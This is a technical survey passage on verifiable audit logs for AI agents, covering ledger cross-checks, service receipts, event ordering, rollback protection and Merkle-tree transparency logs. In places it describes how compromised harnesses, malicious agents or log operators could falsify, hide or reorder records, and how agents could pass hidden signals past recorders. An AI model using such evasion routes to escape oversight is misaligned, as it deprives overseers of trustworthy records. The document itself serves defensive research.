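| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

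The first row has two false-alarm figures because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records with only the exemptions they had named beforehand, and one with all of them. Most of the 37 were flagged for a harmless reason: the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it never appears in the model traffic. The researchers had already exempted this output for one harness and extended the exemption to two more. The extension is reasonable, but because they made it after reading these records, one in 115 isn't a fair estimate of how often the check would raise a false alarm on new ones.

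The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. They also confirmed that the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything. When they compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, the reverse check flagged every one. However, the runs used the same five harnesses on which the researchers had developed the rules. The zero false alarms show that the rules work with a new model, but a new harness would need its own rules and might need new exemptions. The last row depends on a correction to how the researchers read one harness's database. With the scoring program they had registered in advance, the total would be 47 of 56.

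SWE-agent's missing tool calls tested the search for omissions on errors that nobody planted. The search flagged 15 of the 19 GPT-5.5 runs with missing calls, which is useful but a lower rate than the 29 of 30 for removals the researchers made themselves.

### A harness that also lies to the model

A ledger of model traffic cannot expose a false record if the harness gave the model the same false information, because the two accounts agree. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its record. The sandbox's log exposed the false reports because it included the exit code that the test program returned when it finished. That code still indicated failure. Checking the exit codes caught the false reports in all 11 runs where they occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

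An exit code gives little information about what a program produced. If a harness altered the details of the last tool output but not the result, neither part of the ledger would show the change.

The two main comparisons also cover only what passed between the harness and the model. If a compromised harness deleted the table without any request from the model, the sandbox would log the program that the harness started, but neither comparison would report it, because neither checks the list of programs against the record. An auditor would need another check to catch the deletion. The study's strong results therefore apply to false accounts of the conversation, and only partly to actions that the harness hid.

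In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found one weakness in the committed check, and a small repair fixed it. The study used only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and one research team ran everything. The ledger is complete only if the proxy is the harness's sole route to the model. The researchers enforced this for the GPT-5.5 runs by blocking all the harness's other network connections.

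### Where to put a second writer

Dai and colleagues recorded the model traffic and the operating system's activity, but a company can place a second writer elsewhere too.

| Place | What it records | What it can miss | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies | Actions the harness takes without asking the model | The gateway's operator |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls and their arguments | Actions that reach a service by another route | The gateway's operator |
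| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, exit codes | The reason for an action, and its effects on other machines | Anyone who controls the machine |
| Receiving service | The requests it received and what it did | Actions at services that keep no such record | The service |
| Model provider's stored copy | Calls to that provider's models | Calls to other providers, and everything a model gateway misses | The provider |

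A model gateway is the best source for why an agent acted, since it holds the text the model read and the model's reply. A tool gateway can also block an action, so it is the natural place to check for a grant. Kodathala's authorisation gateway, described earlier, works in this position. But a harness that also has the database's password can bypass the gateway, so the company should give that password only to the gateway.

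Operating-system records can catch a harness that starts programs secretly, but they are hard to interpret. They might show that a program connected to the database, but not which command it sent over the encrypted connection.

The model provider's copy is valuable because the company running the agent can't alter it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results with either source. For the other two harnesses, which received the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company that plans to rely on these copies should test whether it can retrieve them, and should save them promptly.

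For the table deletion, the database is the most useful second writer, because the harness can't delete the table without it, whatever route it takes. The auditor can match the two logs using an identifier that the harness attaches to each command. A deletion in the database's log without a matching H record means that the harness left the command out of its log or that someone else used its account. An H record without a matching deletion could mean that the command failed, that it was lost in the network, or that the harness recorded a command it never sent.

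### Sello: receipts from the receiving service

The database in the example belongs to the company, but agents also use many services run by others. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do. The protocol, Sello, sends these receipts to the agent's owner without passing them through the agent or the company that operates it.

The service first needs to know who should be able to read the receipt. The agent already presents an authorisation token, a signed statement of what it may do. Sello adds the owner's public encryption key to that token. The agent can't substitute another key without breaking the token's signature. The rest works as follows:

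1. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the result, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was refused.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key pk_O and signs the encrypted version with its own private key sk_S: Sign(sk_S, Encrypt(pk_O, receipt)).
4. It publishes this in a transparency log, a public append-only log.
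5. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the hash of the token, then checks the signatures and decrypts them.

If the database did this, the owner would find a receipt for the deletion even if the harness never wrote H#42. A compromised harness couldn't forge or change the receipt, because it doesn't have the database's signing key.

Encryption keeps the contents private, but anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. An outsider could learn that one agent called a medical database forty times in a night. The receipt normally contains only hashes of the request and the result, so to prove which table the agent deleted, the owner needs a copy of the original request to compare with the hash, unless the service adds the table's name in an optional field. If the owner loses the decryption key, they can't read any past receipts.

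Receipts require little computing time or storage. Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one on a laptop. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, so 100,000 receipts would need about 47 MB. The timings exclude sending receipts to a public log, which the service can do after it has answered the agent.

Sello's receipts are hard to forge, but some can be missing without the owner noticing. An agent that acts only through services that don't issue receipts leaves no trace in the log, so its owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. A log operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The owner could detect this by downloading the whole log, or make receipts harder to withhold by having services publish each one in several logs.

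Adoption is the bigger problem. Figuera acknowledges that no services issue Sello receipts or currently have a reason to. One suggestion is to pay for a service only if it issues a receipt. In the meantime, a company can get some of the benefit by asking its most important suppliers for signed records of its agents' actions.

### HANSARD's five capture points

Sardianos and colleagues chose the five kinds of event listed in the previous section because an agent can't avoid them if it is to do anything at all. The recorders run outside the agents, and each keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment. In the table-deletion example, they might capture the following:

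| Capture point | What it might record |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model | The reply in which the model proposes the deletion |
| Tool calls | The delete command |
| Messages between agents | Another agent's remark that nobody uses the table |
| Writes to memory | A saved note that the table is obsolete |
| Task handoffs | An instruction from a planning agent to clean up the database |

The last three could explain a mistake that began long before the deletion. If the agent had copied the note about the table from an untrusted web page, the memory recorder would show when that text entered the agent's memory.

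The gap detection described in the previous section works only on channels that pass through a recorder. If an approved tool call starts a script that deletes a second table an hour later, the recorder may record the command that started the script but not the second deletion. Two agents might also pass hidden signals in messages that look ordinary. The recorder would store the messages, but gap detection would not reveal the signals because no number would be missing. A claim of completeness under HANSARD therefore covers only the channels that the operator has listed as recorded.

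Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may conclude from the records. A complete, sealed log from one recorder supports only a description of what that recorder captured. Investigators must rerun the events without the agent's action, and see whether the harm still tends to occur, before they say the action caused it. They also need agreement from independent recorders run by different organisations before they name a responsible person or organisation. Requiring this agreement is sensible because a single dishonest recorder could otherwise blame anyone. Rerunning the events may be impossible, though, if a commercial provider has since changed its model.

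### Collusion, privacy and storage

A second log adds little protection if the same person can change both. The company in the example has three emitters, but if one administrator manages all three, that administrator could remove both H#42 and D#903. Counting the people and organisations that would have to collude to hide or falsify an action is therefore more useful than counting logs. Dai and colleagues' own ledger has this weakness, since whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite it. For model calls, the model provider's copies make up for this.

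Services can also collude with the operator. Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. If an action normally involves several services, an auditor can compare their receipts and treat one with no counterpart as suspicious, such as a payment recorded by the bank but not by the seller. This comparison doesn't help if the agent deals with only one service and that service lies for the operator.

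A second writer also creates a second copy of sensitive data. A model gateway that stores everything will hold customers' details, business secrets and any passwords that appear in the agent's prompts. Zhao suggests that the second writer keep only the information needed to decide the claim. For the table deletion, that might be the agent's identity, the table's name, the time and the hash of the grant. But a brief record can show that two accounts disagree without showing why.

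HANSARD separates record contents from their hashes. Each organisation would publish its hashes continuously and release the contents only under legal process. It could also keep the hashes for years after deleting the contents. If another party still had a copy of a deleted record, an investigator could check that copy against the hash.

The ledger's storage needs were manageable in Dai and colleagues' tests. It needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and in practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record after every step and the researchers kept every version. A company could reduce this by saving only what changed at each step. It could also keep the full text for the few weeks when an investigation is most likely to start, then keep only the hashes and the main details of dangerous actions.

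## How can the order of events be proved when several components write at once?

In the table-deletion example, the agent had permission only if A#17, the approval service's grant, came before H#42, the harness's delete command. The harness numbers its own records in order, so H#41 came before H#42. But 17 and 42 belong to different series, so comparing them doesn't show which record came first. Comparing the records' timestamps may not show it either, because they come from different clocks, which may disagree, as a later section explains.

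An order is total if, for any two events, one comes first. A partial order leaves some pairs unordered. Each emitter's numbers give a total order of its own records, but the records of all three emitters together are only partially ordered until something connects them.

### Happened-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined such an order without using real time. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if any of these is true:

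- a and b took place in the same component, and a came first
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. They can be hours apart, but neither could have influenced the other. Lamport says he got the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have caused the other.

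If the harness in the example waits for the grant, messages connect all four records in the order H#41 → A#17 → H#42 → D#903. If it asks for permission but deletes the table without waiting for an answer, then H#41 → A#17 and H#41 → H#42 → D#903, but A#17 is concurrent with both H#42 and D#903. The difference matters to an auditor because in the second case the harness didn't act on the grant, even if the service granted the request a moment before the deletion.

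### Logical clocks and vector clocks

Lamport's logical clock gives each component a counter, which the component advances at each event and attaches to every message it sends. When a component receives a message, it moves its own counter past the attached value. If event a could have influenced event b (written a → b), then a has the lower number.

A vector clock keeps a separate count for every component. *Who invented vector clocks?* traces the idea to papers by Colin Fidge (1988) and Friedemann Mattern (1989), who apparently worked independently. According to EPFL's entry on vector clocks, each component adds one to its own count at every event and sends all its counts with its messages. For each component, the receiver keeps the higher of its existing count and the one it received.

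The table shows both clocks for both versions. The vectors list the counts for the harness, the approval service and the database. Receiving a message and writing the resulting record count as one event.

| Record | Logical clock, harness waits | Logical clock, harness doesn't wait | Vector clock, harness waits | Vector clock, harness doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H#41 | 1 | 1 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
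| A#17 | 2 | 2 | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |
| H#42 | 3 | 2 | (2,1,0) | (2,0,0) |
| D#903 | 4 | 3 | (2,1,1) | (2,0,1) |

When the harness doesn't wait, A#17 and H#42 both get the logical time 2. Lamport breaks such ties by ranking the components in an arbitrary order. If the ranking is alphabetical, A comes before H, and the sorted log shows a request, a grant, a command and a deletion, as if the harness had waited. This doesn't matter for Lamport's purpose of making several computers process the same requests in the same order, but an auditor who took the sorted log as evidence would clear a harness that broke the rules.

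Vector clocks reveal the violation. If a → b, no count in a's vector is higher than the matching count in b's. A#17 has the higher count for the approval service and H#42 has the higher count for the harness, so the two are concurrent. The zero in the middle of H#42's vector means the harness had received nothing from the approval service when it sent the command.

However, the harness writes that vector itself. A compromised harness can guess that the service's next count will be 1 and put (2,1,0) in H#42 before any grant exists.

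### Putting the earlier record's hash in the later one

A hash is much harder to guess than a count. If H#42 contains the hash of A#17, then A#17 must have existed when the harness wrote H#42, regardless of what any clock shows. Maniatis and Baker use this property to define the direction of time in *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*. If b is the hash of a, then someone knew a before anyone could know b.

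The argument works only if nobody could have predicted A#17. The harness might guess a record that contains the word "granted", the number 17 and a time rounded to the second. The hash should therefore also cover the service's signature, which the harness can't forge.

The hash proves the order of the records, but not the order of the actions they describe. A compromised harness could delete the table at 14:00:25, receive the grant at 14:00:45, and only then write an H#42 that contains the grant's hash. To prevent this, the harness can send H#42 with the delete command, and the database can reject the command unless H#42 contains the hash of a valid grant. The database then puts the hash of H#42 in D#903. Since the grant already contains the hash of H#41, the four records form a chain in which each one must have existed before the next. Setting the approval service's clock back no longer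 helps an attacker, because an uncompromised database won't execute a command whose grant doesn't exist yet.

If no chain of hashes connects two records, their order remains unproved. Suppose the approval service withdraws its grant in A#18 just as the harness sends the command, and neither record cites the other. The harness may have sent the command before receiving A#18, or it may have received A#18 and ignored it, and the missing hash is consistent with both. The database could settle the matter by requesting the grant's current status from the approval service just before the deletion and citing the signed reply, which would require one more exchange of messages.

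Events can also be connected in ways the system doesn't record. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city who enters a second request on another. The computers can't detect the call, so they may put the second request first. Lamport's remedy is for the caller to pass on the first request's timestamp so that the friend can ask for a later one. With hashes, the caller would pass on a reference to the first record, and the friend would include it in the second. The same problem arises when a manager approves an agent's action by phone.

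### When agents delegate to other agents

Hash links can also show how work passed from one agent to another. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each do part of a task, add their result to a list of completed work and pass the list to the next agent.

The researchers tested teams of four agents, each holding some of the facts needed for an answer. They let one malicious agent tamper with the list, the attack mentioned in the first section. They counted only tasks that the team solved without an attacker and in which the malicious agent took part. The edits made 43% of these tasks fail with gpt-6.1-sol and 56% with the weaker Qwen3.8-27B-FP8.

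In their defence, the agent at step i signs a message that includes its result, the remaining work, the names of the sender and the recipient, and the hash of the previous message:

m_i = (task, time, i, deadline, sender, recipient, result, remaining work, allowed agents, H(m_(i-1)))

An agent passes the whole series of signed messages to the next agent, which checks every signature and hash before it starts work. These checks take milliseconds in a task that lasts about 45 seconds.

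If agents split a task into parallel parts, single step numbers no longer work, so each message cites the hashes of all the messages it depends on. Two parallel subtasks have no order between them, but the message that combines their results must come after both. If a planning agent had told the coding agent to clean up the database, H#41 could cite the hash of that instruction.

The checks caught every edited list while the task was still running. But an auditor can't tell whether the sender passed on a bad message or the recipient is falsely accusing the sender, so Laws and colleagues blame both and suggest watching for agents repeatedly involved in broken links.

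An agent can still falsify its own result, and the record's signature and hash will be correct. The researchers gave such records to a language model, which named the right agent 83% of the time. They had told it to assume an attack had occurred, so this figure doesn't show how often it would wrongly name an agent in an ordinary run.

A malicious agent can also sign two different messages for the same step and send them to different agents. An auditor who obtains both messages can prove that the agent was dishonest. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't collude. If the second and fourth agents did, the second could remove the honest third agent's work by signing a new message addressed directly to the fourth. The shortened series would pass every check, and the auditor would have to ask the third agent for its copy to discover the fraud.

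### When a request passes through several controls

A single agent's request may also pass through several security components before it takes effect. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a design in which each component signs a receipt with the hashes of what it received and what it passed on. A verifier has a fixed list of the components, their order and the keys they may use. It rejects a chain of receipts with a gap in its sequence numbers, a component in the wrong place or the wrong number of steps. Truncation is easier to detect here than in an open log because the verifier knows how long the chain should be.

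The recorded order can be correct even when a step is fraudulent. In one example, a policy gateway approves a payment to a named merchant, and the next component replaces the merchant's name with an attacker's bank account. Hashes would correctly show that the replacement followed the approval, so the verifier also requires a statement from a trusted directory that the account belongs to that merchant.

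Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work, such as payments and email, with 20 variations of each. The complete design prevented harm in all 2,560 attacks, while the best incomplete design let 65.6% through. The incomplete design checked the company's policy at the gateway and issued a single-use permit for the final action, but didn't check what happened in between. The complete design also finished all 700 legitimate tasks and took a median of 4.21 milliseconds to verify a chain.

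These results don't measure how well the design detects reordering or truncation. Zheng and Yang assume an attacker who can do both, but neither is among the 32 faults they tested. The checks are simple comparisons, so they probably work, but the zero result doesn't show that they do. The tests were also synthetic and used no language model, and Zheng and Yang warn against treating the result as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

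### Who controls the order of arrival

A collector can order records from several emitters by numbering them as they arrive. But a dishonest collector can store H#42 before A#17 even if A#17 arrived first. It can build a valid hash chain over both, and every emitter's signature will still verify.

Even an honest collector can get the order wrong. Lamport shows this with an example in which one computer sends a request to a central scheduler and then sends a message to a second computer. After receiving the message, the second computer sends the scheduler its own request, which can arrive before the first. Similarly, the approval service might send A#17 to the collector through a slow relay, and H#42 might arrive before it.

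A network attacker can cause this on purpose. Delaying the approval service's records by ten seconds would make a properly approved deletion look unauthorised. Making a late grant look timely is harder. If the service granted the request at 14:00:45, the attacker would have to delay H#42 and D#903 by about 20 seconds, and a sudden delay that long would set off the 13-second heartbeat timer described earlier.

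An attacker could avoid the alarm by increasing the delay gradually. If each heartbeat is delayed two seconds more than the last, the heartbeats arrive 12 seconds apart and the timer never runs out. After eleven heartbeats, the harness's records are 22 seconds late. The collector can detect this by comparing the time in each heartbeat with its own clock, provided the two clocks roughly agree.

If record H#42 contains the hash of record A#17, none of these attacks can reverse their order without leaving a contradiction. The auditor can use the hash instead of the order of arrival to tell that A#17 came first.

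### One recorder, separate chains or receipts

A company with several emitters can organise its records in three main ways.

| Design | Effect on speed | Order it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One recorder for every component | Every component waits for the recorder | A total order, if the recorder is honest |
| A chain for each emitter, merged later | No waiting | The order within each chain, and between chains only where hashes connect them |
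| A signed receipt for each record on arrival | One round trip per record, if the emitter waits | The order of arrival, if the collector is honest |

Rhodes and Kang use a single trusted recorder that numbers every event, and each event also includes a reference to the event that led to it. An auditor can therefore tell whether one event depended on another or was merely stored after it. Any two changes to the same resource must have a definite order, and permission must come before the action it covers. The design added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to batches of simultaneous work. These figures come from an early prototype on one machine, and a recorder reached over a network would take longer. An intruder who stole the recorder's key could forge any order.

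Separate chains are faster and keep working if one component fails, but a program has to merge them. It should order records by their hash links first and mark any pairs that remain unordered. If it sorts everything by timestamp alone, the auditor can't tell which parts of the order are proven and which are guesses.

The receipts can be the signed acknowledgements described earlier, and they also help to prove order if the emitter waits for them. Suppose the approval service releases its grant only after the collector confirms that it has stored A#17. The harness can't act on the grant before then, so an honest collector will always store A#17 before H#42. If the receipt gives A#17's position and the service keeps the receipt, the collector can't afterwards change that position without contradicting its own signature. To save time, the company can keep separate chains with hash links for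 everything and wait for receipts only before dangerous actions.

### Logs that include each other's hashes

Organisations that don't trust each other may be unable to agree on a recorder or collector. Maniatis and Baker propose that each organisation keep its own log and regularly include the others' latest hashes in it. They call this timeline entanglement. A log's next hash is:

T_(i+1) = H(i || T_i || H(s_i || e_i))

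Here s_i is a hash of the log's own state, and e_i is a hash of everything it has received from the other logs. An exchange between two logs works as follows:

1. The first log sends its latest hash, signed, with a proof that it extends the last one it sent.
2. The second log checks the proof and stores the hash, which then influences its own next hash.
3. The second log returns a receipt proving this.

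Both now have proof that everything in the first log up to that point came before everything in the second log after it.

Suppose an outside firm runs the approval service, and its log exchanges hashes with the company's log every minute in both directions. The company can then prove, without trusting the firm's clock, that the grant, A#17, came after the hash the company sent at 13:59 and before the firm's hash that it stored at 14:01. This shows that nobody wrote the grant a week later, but not whether A#17 came before H#42, which the harness wrote five seconds after the grant. More frequent exchanges would narrow the interval but require more messages and computing, so a direct hash link is better for closely spaced events.

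If the firm that kept the log closes, the company can still place A#17 on its own timeline, as long as it collected the proof in time. A dishonest firm could keep two versions of its log and show them to different partners, which the next section discusses. Maniatis and Baker point out that this would leave the position of some of the firm's records unproved, but couldn't reverse the order of events in two honest logs.

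With a plain hash chain, a proof that one step preceded another has to cover every step in between. Maniatis and Baker shorten the proof by adding links that jump ahead 2, 4, 8 or more steps. A proof from step 17 to step 21, for example, passes only through steps 18 and 20. Even for a log with a billion steps, the longest proof is about 20 KB. They report that the system could entangle several hundred services using roughly 2% to 8% of an ordinary PC's processing power.

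### Restoring an old snapshot

Running numbers and hash links work only if an emitter never returns to an earlier state. Suppose the approval service allows one deletion a day, and an attacker copies its disk just after it writes A#16. The service then writes A#17, which grants the day's deletion. The attacker restores the copy and submits another request. The service now has no record of the first grant, so it issues a second one, also numbered 17. Both records have valid signatures and contain the hash of A#16, so an auditor who receives only one of them finds nothing wrong. The copy also contains forward-secure keys that the service has since erased, so an attacker who can read them can rewrite every record made after the copy.

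Running the service in a trusted execution environment doesn't stop an attacker from replacing its saved state with an older one. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) explain in *CRISP* that these environments protect a running program but not the state it saves on disk. Cloud platforms restart services often, and each restart gives an attacker a chance to make the replacement.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up, kept somewhere the snapshot doesn't reach. In *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007), Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed A2M, a small trusted component that keeps a log and signs statements about its contents. Levin, Douceur and colleagues reduced this in *TrInc* (2009) to little more than a counter and a key. To protect record r, the emitter sends the device the record's hash and a new counter value c'. If c' is higher than the current value c, the device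 moves its counter to c' and returns:

Sign(sk_T, encode(device, c, c', H(r)))

Here sk_T is the device's private key. For A#17, the device signs the step from 16 to 17. After the attacker restores the snapshot, the service requests the same step again, but the device rejects the request because its counter is already at 17. The signature includes both values, so a skipped number is also visible. A crash can also cause a skip if it happens after the device advances its counter but before the service saves the record.

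Hardware counters can be slow and can wear out. Matetic and colleagues reported in *ROTE* (2017) that the counters in Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment, took 80 to 250 milliseconds to update and wore out after about a million updates. An agent that writes 3,000 records a day would take most of a year to reach that limit, but a hundred such agents on one machine would take only a few days.

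ROTE instead has several machines keep copies of each other's counters. An attacker would have to reset all of them to restore an older state unnoticed. An update takes one or two milliseconds on a fast local network. *Nimble* (2023), by Angel, Basu and colleagues, offers a similar service for cloud applications, using small trusted programs on several machines and ordinary cloud storage. It handled tens of thousands of requests per second in under 3.2 milliseconds each with an in-memory store, and several thousand per second in about 30 milliseconds each with Microsoft's Azure Table storage. Either system would be fast enough to protect every tool call an agent makes.

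Counters also block restores that the company needs, for instance after a faulty update corrupts the approval service's data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a system that permits such a restore if a policy authorises it and blocks all other restores. For an agent's records, the restored service should continue from the counter's current value and begin with a signed record of who authorised the restore and which snapshot they used. Otherwise an auditor would have to work out from the gap alone whether the company had repaired the service or an attacker had rolled it back.

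## How can a log operator be stopped from rewriting history or showing two versions of it?

The operator of the collector in the table-deletion example may have reasons to change its log. The operator can't forge the signed record A#17, but can remove it and rebuild the hash chain. A copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere lets an auditor detect the change, but the auditor has to recompute the chain record by record.

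*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares how much data is needed to prove that an event belongs to a log. In a log of 80 million events, a hash chain requires an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, while the paper's design requires about 3 KB. The paper also assumes a stronger adversary than forward-secure schemes do, because the log operator may be dishonest from the start and not only after a break-in.

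### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Crosby and Wallach's design builds on the Merkle tree. A Merkle tree hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Suppose the log holds eight records: the four from the example and the harness's next four, H#43 to H#46. The tree consists of these hashes:

- a_1 to a_8, one for each record, where a_i = H(0 || r_i)
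- b_1 = H(1 || a_1 || a_2), and in the same way b_2, b_3 and b_4 for the other pairs
- c_1 = H(1 || b_1 || b_2) and c_2 = H(1 || b_3 || b_4)
- root = H(1 || c_1 || c_2)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. Changing H#42 changes a_3, b_2, c_1 and the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that in Trillian, an open-source program for running such logs, a change to any record changes the hashes at every level above it.

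An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree with a given root. For H#42, the third record, the operator sends three hashes: a_4, b_1 and c_2. A reader who has H#42 and the root then computes:

1. a_3 = H(0 || H#42)
2. b_2 = H(1 || a_3 || a_4)
3. c_1 = H(1 || b_1 || b_2)
4. H(1 || c_1 || c_2), which should equal the root

The reader never needs the other seven records. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

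| Records in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

### Proving that the log has only grown

A reader who returns later can also check that the operator has only added records, using a consistency proof between the old root and the new one.

When the log held the first four records, its root was c_1. To prove that the eight-record log extends the four-record one, the operator sends one hash, c_2. The reader computes H(1 || c_1 || c_2) and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had removed A#17, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to c_1, and the operator couldn't find a value of c_2 that gave a match.

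The proof is this short because four and eight are powers of two. When the log grows from three records to seven, the old root doesn't appear in the new tree, so the reader has to compute both roots from hashes of smaller parts of the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's design, that takes five hashes. Their proofs contain at most two hashes per level of the tree, or about 40 for a million records.

They call their version a history tree because the operator can recompute the root for any earlier length by leaving out the later records. Once part of the tree is full, its hash never changes, so the operator can store that hash permanently. On a single processor core, their prototype added 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when it didn't have to compute the signatures itself. Either rate would be plenty for logging agents' tool calls.

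Crosby and Wallach also found a weakness in Maniatis and Baker's log, described in the previous section, which shortens proofs with links that jump ahead. These links create several paths between the same two records, and a dishonest operator could make the paths disagree. An auditor therefore has to check every record in the log at least once before relying on the short proofs. A history tree has only one path to each record, so a new auditor can use short proofs immediately.

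### Two histories that both verify

Suppose the company runs the collector itself, and its insurance pays only for deletions that nobody approved. The company wants its auditor to see the grant and its insurer not to see it, so it keeps two logs:

| Position | Log for the auditor | Log for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H#41, the request | H#41, the request |
| 2 | A#17, the grant | H#42, the delete command |
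| 3 | H#42, the delete command | D#903, the deletion |
| 4 | D#903, the deletion | H#43, the agent's report |

Each log has its own root. The company can give the insurer a valid inclusion proof for H#42 at position 2 and give the auditor one for the same record at position 3. It can also give each reader valid consistency proofs as the two logs grow. Each proof covers only one tree, so neither reader has reason to suspect a second.

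If H#42 contained the hash of A#17, as the previous section recommends, the insurer would at least know that a record was missing. Otherwise, the two readers can find out only by comparing what they hold. The company can't merge the two logs without failing a consistency check, so it has to prevent that comparison for as long as both readers use the log.

### Comparing checkpoints

Before readers can compare roots, the operator has to commit to them. It does this by signing a checkpoint:

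Sign(sk_L, encode(log name, number of records, root))

Here sk_L is the operator's private key. If the auditor and the insurer each have a checkpoint for four records, but the checkpoints have different roots, they can prove to anyone that the operator signed two histories. Without the signatures, the company could accuse one of them of inventing a root.

If the checkpoints cover different numbers of records, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. A refusal is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures, because the operator can blame a technical fault. Readers should therefore also ask for the root at the same number of records.

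A monitor downloads the whole log, recomputes the root and examines the records. The approval service's team could run one to look for missing grants or grants the service never made. In its comparison of verifiable data structures, Google says every client should make checks such as inclusion proofs, but expects only a few dedicated auditors to carry out full audits. A monitor that receives only one version of the log can't detect the other.

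Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits a record to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately. This also prevents the submitter from later helping the operator undo the record. Each checkpoint must be checked by at least one honest auditor, though not by all of them. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a checkpoint, it can falsify the records behind it without being caught.

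Readers of an agent's log may not know about each other. A company's auditor, its insurer and a customer with a complaint have no regular way to exchange checkpoints, and the company has no incentive to provide one. As an alternative, Crosby and Wallach mention publishing each checkpoint where everyone will find the same one.

### Cosigners and quorums

Cosigners compare versions of the log so that readers don't have to. A cosigner needs to store only the last checkpoint it signed, not the whole log. When the operator sends a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, the cosigner checks the proof and adds its signature if the proof is valid. An honest cosigner that has signed the auditor's version will refuse to sign the insurer's, because no valid proof connects the two. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol designed to have a diverse group check and publicly log an important statement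 before anyone accepted it.

Readers accept only checkpoints with enough signatures. Suppose there are n cosigners, and each reader requires q signatures. To show two histories, the operator needs 2q signatures in total. An honest cosigner signs at most one of the two versions, while a dishonest one may sign both. With f dishonest cosigners, the operator can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures. Readers are safe if this is less than 2q, so the number of dishonest cosigners they can tolerate is:

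f = 2q − n − 1

A higher q also makes the log easier to halt, because the operator can't produce an acceptable checkpoint if more than n − q cosigners are offline or refuse to sign. With ten cosigners, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Dishonest cosigners tolerated | Missing cosigners tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

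Seven out of ten is a sensible default. Five would be useless, because the operator could get five honest signatures for each version.

The calculation assumes that all readers use the same ten cosigners. If the auditor and the insurer had separate lists, the operator could get a full set of honest signatures for each history. It also assumes the cosigners are independent, so ten run by one company should count as one. A cosigner restored from an old backup may lose its record of what it has signed and approve a second version, which is a good reason to give it one of the monotonic counters described in the previous section.

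Cosigners check that the operator has only added records to the log, not that the records are true or complete. The signatures on an old checkpoint also stay valid, so an operator could hide the latest records by showing a reader yesterday's checkpoint, and readers should therefore require a recent one.

### From web certificates to agent records

The best-known use of these methods is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to identify websites, and a careless or compromised issuer can give an attacker a certificate for someone else's site. RFC 6962, a 2013 specification, describes public logs where site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. Browsers such as Chrome check for evidence that a certificate is in a known log. RFC 9162 revised the design in 2021, but the large certificate logs mostly kept the original format.

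More recent logs store the tree as tiles, which are files that each hold a fixed number of hashes. A full tile never changes, a property Crosby and Wallach also noticed in full parts of their history tree. The operator can therefore serve full tiles from ordinary web storage, and readers can work out proofs themselves. Rekor, the Sigstore project's public log for software signatures, moved to tiles with its second version in 2025. Figuera's Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for agents' actions, uses Rekor as its reference log.

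The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended the approach beyond certificates. Its architecture for supply chains, SCITT, became RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a transparency service that accepts signed statements about any product. The approval service could use one for A#17 as follows:

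1. It signs A#17 and submits it.
2. The transparency service checks that the record meets its rules, for instance that the signer is on an approved list.
3. It adds the record to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the record is in the log.

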